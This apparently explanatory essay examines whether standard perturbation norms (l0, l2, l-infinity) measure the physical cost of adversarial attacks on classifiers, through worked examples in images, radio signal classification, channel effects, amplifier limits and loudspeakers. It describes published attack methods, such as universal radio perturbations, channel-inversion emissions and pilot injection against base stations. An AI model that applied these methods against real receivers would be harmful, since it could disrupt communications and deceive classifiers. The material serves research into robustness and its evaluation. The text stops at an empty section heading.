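# Which norms measure the physical cost of adversarial perturbations

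## The norms, and what physical cost means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model err. The best-known examples are altered photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added faint patterns to pictures that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled them as ostriches. Models that take in sound, radio signals or meter readings have the same weakness.

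Researchers usually report the size of a perturbation as a distance between the original input and the altered one, most often the l0, l2 or l-infinity distance. These distances became standard in image classification, where the attacker edits a file and a large change is no more expensive than a small one. In a physical attack, a larger perturbation can cost more money. A stronger signal drains a transmitter's battery faster, a brighter projection needs a more powerful lamp, a larger sticker takes more vinyl and perhaps a ladder, and falsifying ten electricity meters may require breaking into all ten. Researchers have mostly studied whether the distances match what people notice, rather than whether they match these expenses.

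### Four measures of one change

Write the perturbation as a list of N numbers, δ = (δ₁, …, δ_N), one for each coordinate of the input. A coordinate may be a pixel, a sound sample or a reading. Four measures of size recur:

- the l0 distance, $\|\delta\|_0$, is the number of coordinates with $\delta_i \neq 0$;
- the l1 norm, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, is the sum of the absolute changes;
- the l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary Euclidean length;
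- the l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any one coordinate.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the l1 or l2 norm, and l-infinity is the limit as p goes to infinity. The l0 distance, which counts the changed coordinates, is a norm only by custom, because doubling every entry would double a true norm but doesn't change the count.

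The four measures constrain one another. If k coordinates change, so that $k = \|\delta\|_0$, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; k\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

When a single coordinate changes, all five quantities are equal. When all k coordinates change by the same amount, the last three are equal and as far above the l-infinity norm as possible. The inequality $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \|\delta\|_\infty$ also bounds the l2 norm when only the total change and the largest change are known.

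Under these inequalities, the l-infinity norm can still vary by a factor of √N for a fixed l2 norm. That factor is 28 for the 28-by-28-pixel images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, and about 2,500 for a colour photograph of 2048 by 1024 pixels.

Two perturbations of a signal with 256 real samples mark the ends of the range. The spread perturbation changes every sample by 0.1, and the concentrated perturbation changes only one sample, by 1.6.

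| | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread perturbation | 256 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Concentrated perturbation | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two perturbations have the same l2 norm because 256 × 0.1² and 1.6² both equal 2.56. The spread perturbation's l1 norm is 16 times that of the concentrated one, while its l-infinity norm is one-sixteenth as large. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) scores this difference in shape with the Hoyer measure, $(\sqrt{N} - \|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2)/(\sqrt{N}-1)$, which runs from 0 when all coordinates change equally to 1 when only one changes. The spread perturbation scores 0 and the concentrated one scores 1, the largest difference possible. If the l2 norm is a good guide to some physical cost, that cost should be about the same for both perturbations.

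The l2 norm is hard to interpret physically because it depends on how finely the input is sampled. A change of 0.1 on each of 256 samples has an l2 norm of 1.6. Sampling the same waveform four times as often doubles the norm to 3.2, though the physical change is the same. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this effect with images of digits. They enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and measured the perturbation that made a linear classifier fail on 99% of test images. Its l2 norm rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel hardly moved (0.16 against 0.155), and the perturbations looked no stronger. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in the survey *Security Matters*, mention dividing the l2 norm by the number of coordinates as a remedy, but warn that this understates the distortion of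 large inputs. The norm of a uniform change grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates, so dividing by that square root corrects for input size.

### Where the three distances came from

The l2 norm came first. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change with the smallest l2 norm that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the answer with a standard numerical optimiser. Across six classifiers of digits, the average root-mean-square change per pixel ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. The lowest figure corresponds to an l2 norm of about 1.6 over 784 pixels. They did not defend the choice of the l2 norm in particular. They needed some measure of smallness because they were testing the assumption that a change too slight to see does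 not alter what a picture shows, and so should not alter its label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did argue for a norm, and they began from hardware. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every coordinate changes by less than the sensor or the file can record, a sensible classifier should not react, and a bound on the l-infinity norm expresses exactly that condition. Their second step concerns a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who shifts each of n coordinates by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The l-infinity norm stays at ε however large n becomes, while the effect on the sum grows in proportion to n. (Tanay and Griffin reply that the unperturbed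 sum grows with n too, so the relative effect stays constant.)

The hardware argument fits only some of the experiments in the paper. For GoogLeNet, a classifier of photographs, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. For digits it was 0.25, or 64 grey levels out of 255, which is far coarser than any rounding in the file. The justification for this larger value was that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Even where the hardware argument holds, it concerns the resolution of the defender's sensor, not the attacker's equipment. Tanay and Griffin call the choice "reasonable but arbitrary". They point out that changing one corner pixel by ε has the same l-infinity norm as changing every pixel by ε, though no viewer would call the two changes equal.

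The l0 distance came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Their method ranks pairs of pixels by how strongly they push the classifier towards a target label, alters the best pair, and repeats until the label flips or the share of altered pixels reaches a ceiling. They set the ceiling because people might easily identify a heavily distorted sample. The method succeeded 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) also counts altered features, and reports that its training method raised the average minimum number an attacker had to alter by 790% for one network and 556% for another.

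Carlini and Wagner broke that defence with a separate attack for each of the three distances, and all three attacks succeeded on every image they tried. They relied on earlier work for the idea that such norms roughly approximate human perceptual distance, but added that none does so perfectly and did not judge which is best. In a footnote, they write that hidden voice commands, which are noises that a phone obeys but a person cannot make out, are strictly speaking not adversarial examples because they do not resemble the original input.

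In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) uses the norm to mark out a region around each labelled picture where the label still holds, and calls it a common misconception that perturbations should be small in order to be invisible. The region should be as large as possible, so that researchers can test a model on many unlabelled inputs. In Goodfellow's example, the closest pair of digits by l2 norm, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel has an l2 norm of 4.8, yet leaves a 4 clearly recognizable as a 4. An l2 limit loose enough to allow this noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. Under the l-infinity norm, the noise is smaller than the change of digit, at 0.3 compared with 1.0. Goodfellow limits this preference for l-infinity to visual recognition.

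So the distances are proxies for whether a viewer would overlook the change, or for whether the correct label still applies. Nobody in this history chose one based on the physical cost of making the change. Duhme and colleagues observe that researchers still default to p = 1, 2 or infinity without further investigation. Their own tests favour values of p between 1.3 and 1.5, but the criteria are sparsity and smoothness, which also bear on whether a person would spot the change.

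### Being noticed and paying

Physical cost is the energy, power, material, equipment or labour an attacker uses to produce a perturbation. Concealment cost is the risk that a person or a detector notices it. One can be high when the other is low. Putting a bag over a stop sign takes little work, but anyone can see it, while small stickers that fool a car's camera without drawing attention take skill and preparation.

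Norms are an inconsistent measure even of how noticeable a perturbation is. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) compares tools that alter street photographs before upload to stop AI models from working out where the photographer stood. Two of the tools, MM-PGD and GeoShield, add adversarial perturbations under the same l-infinity bound of 8/255. (The main text lists a limit of 0.5 for MM-PGD, but the largest change measured in its images, 0.035, fits the 8/255 given in the appendix.) Over 100 images, GeoShield's pictures were 7.7 times as far from the originals as MM-PGD's on LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network (0.273 against 0.035).

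Coverage can explain only part of the gap that Jin and colleagues attribute to it. GeoShield alters 99.3% of the pixels and MM-PGD 61.3%, but the reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that a typical altered pixel also moved further under GeoShield, by about 5 grey levels compared with fewer than 2 under MM-PGD. GeoShield's perturbation was nearly four times as large in l2 terms, although both methods had the same l-infinity bound. The l-infinity norm can even rank perturbations in the wrong order. A tool that blurs text changed some pixels by 0.34, eleven times GeoShield's maximum, but had an LPIPS distance of only 0.006.

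None of this is a reason to think that one tool has a higher physical cost than another. They all edit a file, which has no physical cost beyond computing time, whichever norm is used.

### The objection to norm budgets

A budget is an upper limit on a perturbation's norm or cost. A norm budget is a strange model of cost because it assigns zero cost to every perturbation within the limit and infinite cost to every perturbation beyond it.

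Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that hardly any real attacker faces a limit on the norm of a perturbation. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules throughout, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may add any perturbation whose norm stays below ε. They looked for a real product or service in which the attacker would have to keep the change indistinguishable, but found no compelling example. Pirates who restream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers put up with obvious changes. A driver who wants to evade traffic cameras can coat the number plate with a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph.

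Their best-known example is the stop sign. Altering the sign subtly takes effort and expertise, and the attack may fail when the light or viewing angle changes. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works every time, yet it is a huge perturbation by any norm when measured in the pixels of the car's camera. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is also a large change in every l_p distance, even though it looks subtle to a viewer.

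They supported the argument with an experiment on the strongest digit classifier at the time, which its designers had trained to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Altering only the background pixels, which left every digit legible, reduced its accuracy to zero. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

The objection does not apply to norms that somebody has tied to a real constraint. Gilmer and colleagues exempt an earlier paper on spam filtering because it gave a realistic justification for its l0 limit. They add that an imperfect malware detector may still be worth having if it relies on features that are costly for the attacker to alter, which is an argument about physical cost or something close to it. Security researchers had a more general tool before norms became the usual measure. In Lowd and Meek's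 framework, as Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts from a malicious input such as a spam message, and a cost function measures how much each modification damages the attacker's purpose.

Part of the reply comes from the same paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the l_p problem as a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy. Asking a person to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. Inside a small enough norm ball, the original label still applies, so a computer can score a model without human help. The many papers that followed show how much a quantifiable rule helps research. Even so, computing the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Success under one norm had also failed to carry over to other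 kinds of attack.

The reply seems sound as a defense of using norms to evaluate models. It doesn't address what attacks cost, and Goodfellow states that these games are tools for basic research, not models of real security. The stop-sign example doesn't settle the question of cost either, because it compares two different attacks. It leaves open whether a larger added signal costs an attacker more than a smaller one. With a transmitter or a loudspeaker it clearly does, and then it matters which norm the cost scales with.

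### What an attacker pays for

The perturbation δ is defined at the model's input, whereas the attacker pays at a device some distance away. The channel, meaning everything between the two that weakens, delays or distorts the emitted signal, decides how much the device must put out for a given δ to arrive. Expenses at the device come in several kinds, which need not rise together:

- Energy, in joules, is what a battery runs out of.
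- Average power is energy divided by time. It governs how hot the device runs and what supply it needs.
- Peak power is the most the device must deliver at any instant, and it determines how large an amplifier or lamp the attacker needs.
- Material means ink, paint, vinyl or paper, and depends mainly on the area covered.
- The number of things touched, such as signs visited or meters opened, drives labour, travel and the count of separate break-ins.
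- One-off equipment is bought before the first attack. Its price stays the same for every perturbation within its capacity, and jumps when the attacker needs a bigger model.

Perturbations with the same energy can need very different peak power, even with a perfect channel. If the samples are voltages, power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the squared l2 norm is proportional to energy. The two 256-sample perturbations have the same l2 norm, so they have the same energy and the same average power over the 256 samples. But the concentrated perturbation puts all its energy into one sample, so it needs 256 times the peak power of the evenly spread one.

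If the numbers are amounts of light added to 256 pixels, the energy is proportional to their plain sum, because light intensity is already proportional to power. The spread perturbation therefore takes 16 times as much energy as the concentrated one. If the numbers are readings from 256 separate meters, the spread perturbation requires breaking into all 256 and the concentrated one requires breaking into only one, however large or small the false readings are.

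## A radio signal that misleads a receiver

Some radio receivers use a neural network to identify the signals they pick up. The most studied task is recognising a signal's modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes bits as changes in the height, phase or frequency of a carrier wave. Spectrum managers use such classifiers to find illegal transmitters, and armies use them to monitor radio traffic. An attacker can broadcast a second signal that adds to the first at the receiver's antenna, so the classifier gets x + δ instead of x. Most of the attacker's expense is electricity and transmitting equipment, so the l2 norm is a more plausible measure of physical cost here than it is for edited photographs.

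### From voltage to energy

To the amplifier that drives it, an antenna behaves much like a fixed resistance R. A voltage v across that resistance delivers a power of v²/R at each instant, and energy is power added up over time. If the perturbation is a list of N voltages spaced T seconds apart, and the spacing is fine enough to capture the waveform, then

$$E = \frac{T}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^2 = \frac{T}{R}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

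The factor T removes the l2 norm's dependence on the sampling rate, because taking four times as many samples quadruples the squared norm but cuts T to a quarter. Doubling every voltage doubles the l2 norm but quadruples the energy the attacker must supply.

Suppose the samples are in volts and a microsecond apart, and the resistance is 50 ohms (the usual value in radio equipment). The spread perturbation (256 samples of 0.1 volts) and the concentrated one (a single sample of 1.6 volts) then take 51 nanojoules each.

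Radio software usually stores each sample as a pair of numbers. The in-phase component I is the part of the wave in step with a reference carrier, and the quadrature component Q is the part a quarter of a cycle out of step. The power averaged over one carrier cycle is (I² + Q²)/2R, so the squared l2 norm of all the I and Q values is still proportional to energy, with an extra factor of one half.

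### The same energy in time and in frequency

Many receivers convert the samples into frequency components before classifying them, and many transmitters compose their signals as frequency components in the first place. The conversion is a discrete Fourier transform. In its unitary form, it is

$$\hat\delta_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\delta_n\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N}, \qquad k = 0,\dots,N-1 .$$

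Parseval's theorem states that $\sum_k|\hat\delta_k|^2 = \sum_n|\delta_n|^2$. The transform can be written as a matrix F whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so $F^{H}F$ is the identity matrix ($F^{H}$ is F transposed, with its entries conjugated). Then $\|F\delta\|_2^2 = \delta^{H}F^{H}F\delta = \|\delta\|_2^2$. An attacker therefore gets the same energy from either list.

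The other three measures have no such property. Transforming the concentrated standard perturbation gives 256 frequency components, each of magnitude 1.6/16 = 0.1. Its l0 distance rises from 1 to 256, its l1 norm rises from 1.6 to 25.6, and its l-infinity norm falls from 1.6 to 0.1. Transforming the spread perturbation has the opposite effect if all its changes have the same sign, giving a single component of 1.6. The attacker would radiate exactly the same wave under either description, yet a budget in any of these three measures depends on which description is used.

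Two details of practical systems break the equality, and both are easy to correct. The first is scaling. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, trained modulation classifiers on time samples and on frequency components, using a transform without the factor 1/√N. For their windows of 128 samples, this multiplies the squared norm by 128. They state the same power budget for attacks in both domains, so a reader who took it as an amount of energy would give the frequency-domain attacker 128 times less energy than the time-domain attacker. The ratio of perturbation to signal is unaffected when both come from the same domain, because the factor cancels.

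The cyclic prefix also affects a perturbation's energy. Wi-Fi and mobile networks use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), in which the transmitter spreads data over many narrow frequencies, converts the result to time samples, and copies the last few samples to the front to protect against echoes. In a system with 1,024 samples and a prefix of 32, the prefix adds about 3% to the energy of a perturbation spread evenly over time. It would double the energy of a perturbation confined to the last 32 samples, and add nothing to one that is zero there. The total energy is a weighted sum of squares in which the copied samples count twice.

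### Budgets relative to the signal and the noise

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced adversarial perturbations to this task and chose the l2 norm because it accounts for the perturbation's power. They attacked a convolutional network trained on RML2016.10a, a public collection of 220,000 simulated signals. The signals cover 11 modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from −20 to 18 decibels (dB). Each input has 256 numbers, 128 in-phase and 128 quadrature.

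They expressed the size of a perturbation with two ratios. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) divides its power by the power of the legitimate signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) divides it by the power of the background noise. Both are usually in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so −10 dB means one tenth and −20 dB one hundredth. The two are linked by

$$\mathrm{PNR\,[dB]} = \mathrm{PSR\,[dB]} + \mathrm{SNR\,[dB]} .$$

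If the signal has ten times the power of the noise (an SNR of 10 dB) and the perturbation has a tenth of the power of the signal (a PSR of −10 dB), the perturbation and the noise have equal power (a PNR of 0 dB). The PSR and the PNR both have the perturbation's squared l2 norm as their numerator, but they describe different constraints on the attacker. When the legitimate signal's power is known, the PSR gives the perturbation power that must reach the receiver. Sadeghi and Larsson use the PNR to test concealment, and call a perturbation imperceptible to the receiver when it is no stronger than the noise.

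The first attack assumes full knowledge of the network and the input. For each possible wrong label, it finds the direction that pushes the classifier towards that label and searches for the smallest step that changes the classifier's output. It then uses the smallest of these steps. With perturbation power near the noise level, the classifier misclassified every signal at all three SNRs plotted. Perturbations one or more orders of magnitude below the noise still reduced its accuracy considerably.

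An attacker rarely knows the exact signal in advance, so the researchers also built a universal perturbation, one fixed waveform that works against many inputs. At a PSR of −10 dB, it halved accuracy. It worked almost as well when they designed it on a different network and shifted it in time at random, so an attacker could repeat one waveform without synchronising it to the victim.

Sadeghi and Larsson also jammed the classifier with random noise of the same power as the universal perturbation, and the noise did far less damage. The two signals have the same l2 norm and would use the same energy if sent from the same transmitter, so careful design lets the attacker do more damage with the same energy. Sadeghi and Larsson conclude that their attack needs much less transmit power than jamming. They measured power at the receiver, but the conclusion holds if the channel weakens both signals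 equally.

Later researchers have applied the same ratio at different points in the system. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested models that infer what people are doing from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. They chose the l2 norm because it "maps directly to signal energy", and set budgets at PSRs of −40, −20, −10 and −5 dB, which allow the perturbation's norm to reach 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% of the signal's. The attacks' average success rate against activity recognition rose from 3% at the smallest budget to 65% at the largest on one dataset, and from 13% to 69% on another.

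Their δ, however, changes data already inside the receiver. The models' inputs are the estimated strengths of many narrow frequency channels, and the preprocessing rescales each channel by its own average and spread. A one-unit change therefore corresponds to a different physical change on each frequency, and the sum of squares no longer measures the energy an attacker would have to radiate. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes placed the attack there because they considered it intractable to compute a worst-case attack through the receiver's automatic gain control and synchronisation. When they also required perturbations to vary as smoothly over frequency and time as a real indoor signal would, average attack success fell from 54% to 27% on the first collection and from 75% to 19% on the second, under the same l2 budgets.

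*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on pilots, known signals that a base station sends so that a phone can estimate the radio channel between them. The phone compresses its estimate with a neural network and sends it back, and the base station uses the result to aim its beams. The paper defines the attacker's budget at the transmitter, as the total energy leaving all the attacker's antennas, including the cyclic prefix, divided by the energy of the legitimate pilots over the same interval. Of the budgets described here, this one comes closest to measuring the energy an attacker uses.

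The designed interference raised the error in the base station's reconstruction from 8% of the channel's energy to 121%, at a PSR of −4 dB (40% of the pilot energy) and with a strong direct path from attacker to phone. Random noise at the same PSR raised the error only to 9%.

Some attackers alter radio data in storage or as it moves between parts of a network. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda, 2025) sets l-infinity budgets between 0.01 and 0.3 for such attacks. The attacker needs access to the data, as with an image file, but does not radiate the perturbation, so its energy is no reason to prefer the l2 norm.

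### What leaves the antenna and what arrives

The attacker has to supply the power for the voltages at the transmitting antenna, but many studies don't distinguish these from the voltages at the receiver. Sahay and colleagues, for instance, set the channel's effect to 1, so their power budget applies to both the transmitted and the received perturbation. They present this as the most stringent threat model, since the perturbation arrives intact.

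Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, accounted for the channel. They defined δ as the emitted perturbation, limited its energy with $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le P_{max}$, and multiplied each coordinate by a gain $h_i$ to get the perturbation that arrives. The gains combine the effects of distance, obstacles and random fading from echoes. In their simulation the attacker is ten times the reference distance away, and by their formula distance alone reduces the amplitude about 500-fold and the power about 250,000-fold.

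The conference paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), justifies the limit by stealth alone. The longer version of the work adds energy efficiency as a second reason. The same inequality therefore limits both detectability and physical cost, although the physical cost arises at the transmitter and the risk of detection mainly at the receiver.

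A uniform loss would do little harm to the l2 norm as a measure, because every perturbation would become dearer by the same factor. Unequal gains do more. To deliver a received perturbation r, the attacker must emit $\delta_i = r_i/h_i$, at an energy proportional to

$$\sum_i \frac{|r_i|^2}{|h_i|^2} .$$

If two coordinates have gains of 1 and 0.1, delivering (1, 1) requires emitting (1, 10), which takes 1² + 10² = 101 units of energy. Delivering (√2, 0) takes 2 units, and delivering (0, √2) takes 200. All three received perturbations have an l2 norm of √2, but the largest energy is 100 times the smallest, a factor equal to the ratio of the squared gains.

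Dividing by the gains is what Kim and colleagues call the channel inversion attack. The attacker first designs the best perturbation for a perfect channel, divides each coordinate by its gain so that the right shape arrives, and then scales the whole emission down to fit the budget. They compare it with an attack that multiplies each coordinate by its gain (strictly, by the gain's complex conjugate), which puts most of the energy where the channel is good. With a budget of 2 units and a desired shape of (1, 1), the example gives:

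| Attack | Emitted | Received | Received energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the gains | (0.14, 1.41) | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.04 |
| Multiply by the gains | (1.41, 0.14) | (1.41, 0.01) | 1.98 |

The first attacker puts 99% of the budget into the weak coordinate and delivers an exact but scaled-down copy of the intended perturbation. The second delivers 50 times as much energy, but in a distorted shape. If the classifier's loss rises along the direction (1, 1), the second attacker's delivered perturbation also has a component in that direction about five times as large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other emission of the same energy could produce a larger one. Kim and colleagues describe the direction of this perturbation as unaffected by the channel, but this holds only for the phase of each coordinate. The direction of the whole vector changes when the gains differ.

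The simulation results match the arithmetic. At an SNR of 10 dB, channel inversion lowered accuracy less than the attack that multiplies by the gains. When the PNR was low, an attack designed without regard to the channel left accuracy close to normal.

Zhai and colleagues found that knowing the channel can matter as much as the attack's energy. They compared attackers who knew only the channel's statistics with attackers who knew the particular channel, keeping the budget at −4 dB and the average gain constant. With no direct path to the phone, the error was 14% with statistical knowledge and 134% with exact knowledge. With a strong direct path, the figures were 121% and 134%, because attackers could already infer most of what they needed from the statistics. Neither the emitted nor the received norm includes the equipment and time needed to measure a channel.

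Even the received energy predicts damage poorly. In the strong-path case, Zhai and colleagues also tested an attacker who beamed random symbols along the direct path. The received energy of the random beam and the designed interference differed by only about 2%, but the random beam caused an error of 36% and the designed interference caused an error of 121%.

The norm can also misrepresent the energy an attacker uses when several receivers pick up the same signal. One broadcast reaches every receiver in range, and Kim and colleagues designed single perturbations that fool several classifiers at once, each behind a different channel. Adding up the received energies would count the same transmission once per victim, even though the transmitter sent it only once.

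### The amplifier's limit

An amplifier must handle a perturbation's highest instantaneous power as well as its mean power. The peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) divides the first by the second. For N real samples,

$$\mathrm{PAPR} = \frac{\max_i \delta_i^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\delta_i^2} = \frac{N\,\|\delta\|_\infty^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2} .$$

It runs from 1 (0 dB), when all samples have the same magnitude, to N, when only one differs from zero. With 50 ohms and a microsecond between samples, the two standard perturbations cost:

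| | Energy | Average power | Peak power | PAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread perturbation | 51 nJ | 0.2 mW | 0.2 mW | 0 dB |
| Concentrated perturbation | 51 nJ | 0.2 mW | 51 mW | 24 dB |

If the 256 numbers were 128 pairs of in-phase and quadrature values, the peak would be the largest I² + Q², and the concentrated perturbation's PAPR would be 128, or 21 dB.

A power amplifier reproduces its input faithfully only up to a certain power. Bielefeld, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Signal Peak Power Constraint of Over-the-Air Federated Learning* that above this level, the signal becomes distorted within its own band and some power leaks into neighbouring bands, where it may interfere with other users. They study a harmless use of radio, in which devices train a shared model by transmitting their updates as analogue waves, but an attacker's amplifier distorts signals in the same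 way. They assume an average power limit of 23 dBm (200 milliwatts) and a peak limit of 26 dBm (400 milliwatts).

Under those two limits, an attacker could raise the spread perturbation until its average power reached 200 milliwatts. The concentrated one would hit the peak limit at an average of only 1.6 milliwatts, so the same amplifier could give it only 1/128 as much energy. Since the peak limit is twice the average limit, a perturbation with a PAPR below 2 (3 dB) reaches the average limit first, and the l2 norm determines what the amplifier can send. Above that ratio, the peak limit comes first and the l-infinity norm determines it. Few waveforms have a PAPR below 2. The signals that Bielefeld and colleagues simulated had a PAPR of about 35 dB, and still about 15 dB after they had repeatedly clipped the peaks and filtered out the leakage.

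The smooth wave that passes through the samples can also rise above the highest of them, so Bielefeld and colleagues calculated PAPR in their multi-frequency system from four times as many samples as the signal strictly needs. This correction matters for attacks designed under an l-infinity budget, which typically change every sample by exactly +ε or −ε. Their PAPR is 0 dB when calculated from these samples alone, but a real wave with such an irregular pattern of signs exceeds ε between them.

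Peaks can also increase electricity use, because an amplifier draws more energy from its supply than it radiates. An ideal class A amplifier draws a constant power set by the highest peak it must reach, so its consumption over N samples is proportional to $N\|\delta\|_\infty^2$. An ideal class B amplifier draws current in proportion to the wave's amplitude at each moment, from a supply voltage matched to the peak, so its consumption is proportional to $\|\delta\|_1\|\delta\|_\infty$.

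If the attacker sizes the amplifier to fit the perturbation, a class A amplifier consumes 256 times as much energy for the concentrated perturbation as for the spread one. A class B amplifier consumes the same for both, since 25.6 × 0.1 and 1.6 × 1.6 both equal 2.56, but it consumes more when a perturbation mixes large and small samples. For example, it would draw about 8.5 times as much for a perturbation of the same l2 norm with half its energy in one sample and half spread evenly over the other 255. The squared l2 norm gives the energy radiated and is a lower bound (up to a constant) on the energy drawn from the battery.

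### A transmitter that alters its own signal

Sometimes the party that makes the perturbation also sends the legitimate signal. A transmitter may want to hide its modulation or its identity from an eavesdropper's classifier, so it sends x + δ from its own antenna. The extra energy is then

$$\|x+\delta\|_2^2 - \|x\|_2^2 = 2\langle x,\delta\rangle + \|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

where ⟨x, δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. An attacker with a separate transmitter pays only for δ and has no such cross term.

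The cross term is often the larger of the two, and it can be negative. For a signal with an energy of 1 and a perturbation with a norm of 0.1 (a PSR of −20 dB), the transmitter needs 21% more energy if δ points the same way as x, 1% more if they are perpendicular, and 19% less if δ points against x. The same l2 norm can therefore correspond to a substantial increase or decrease in transmitted energy. If δ = −x, the perturbation is as strong as the signal, but the transmitter produces it by sending nothing.

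Clipping a signal, for example, lowers both the energy and the peak power that the amplifier must deliver, even though the perturbation (the clipped signal minus the original) has a positive l2 norm.

Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, studied a transmitter that hides its identity in this way. Tiny hardware flaws make each device's signal recognisable, and the perturbation is meant to mislead an eavesdropper who looks for them. Their power budget limits $\|\delta\|_2^2$ and leaves out the cross term. This would be a fair approximation if the perturbation were perpendicular to the signal, but even a random perturbation usually isn't close enough to perpendicular. Each signal has 512 numbers, and a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.044 with any given signal. At −20 dB, that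 makes the cross term about ±0.9% of the signal's energy, nearly as large as the perturbation's own energy, which is 1%. At −40 dB, the cross term would typically be about nine times the perturbation's energy.

Yuan and Sahay also apply the budget to an l-infinity version of the attack, where the choice of norm makes a larger difference. They change each of the 512 numbers by $\sqrt{P_T}$, where $P_T$ is the power budget, and describe this as consistent with the limit $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le P_T$. The squared l2 norm of that perturbation is $512 P_T$, which exceeds the limit by 27 dB. This error does not necessarily affect their measurements, because they report accuracy against a PSR computed from the l2 norm.

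Perturbations with equal energy at the transmitter have unequal effects here as well. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, altered transmitted signals at a PSR of −20 dB to hide their modulation from an eavesdropper. Four standard attacks fooled the eavesdropper's classifier on 92% to 98% of signals. When the eavesdropper used an ordinary filter that kept only the band containing the signal, the perturbations lost roughly 30% of their energy relative to the signal, and the success rates fell to between 41% and 45%. The success rate of a perturbation designed to stay inside the band fell from 93% to 90%.

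## A loudspeaker that misleads microphones

Speech recognisers, voice assistants and a few navigation systems take their input from microphones, so an attacker can target them by playing a sound nearby. As with radio, the attacker pays for electricity and equipment, but a loudspeaker turns only a small share of its electricity into sound, and that share varies with frequency.

### From pressure to energy

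A microphone responds to sound pressure, the small rise and fall of the air around its resting level. In a wave travelling in one direction, the power crossing each square metre is the sound's intensity,

$$I = \frac{p^2}{\rho c},$$

where p is the pressure in pascals, ρ the density of air and c the speed of sound. The product ρc is about 410 in standard units at room temperature. Pressure is therefore an amplitude quantity like voltage, with a power proportional to its square. If δ lists N pressures spaced T seconds apart, the energy crossing each square metre is $\frac{T}{\rho c}\|\delta\|_2^2$. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the spread perturbation (256 samples of 0.1 pascals) and the concentrated one (a single sample of 1.6 pascals) each carry about 0.39 microjoules per square metre.

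Playing sound at this level takes little power. A source that radiates equally in all directions emits about 0.3 milliwatts of sound to produce 0.1 pascals at one metre, which is louder than ordinary conversation. Cone loudspeakers typically convert around 1% of their electricity into sound, so the source would need about 30 milliwatts. A phone battery holding 15 watt-hours could supply that for 500 hours, ignoring the power the amplifier uses when idle.

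### The loudspeaker and the room

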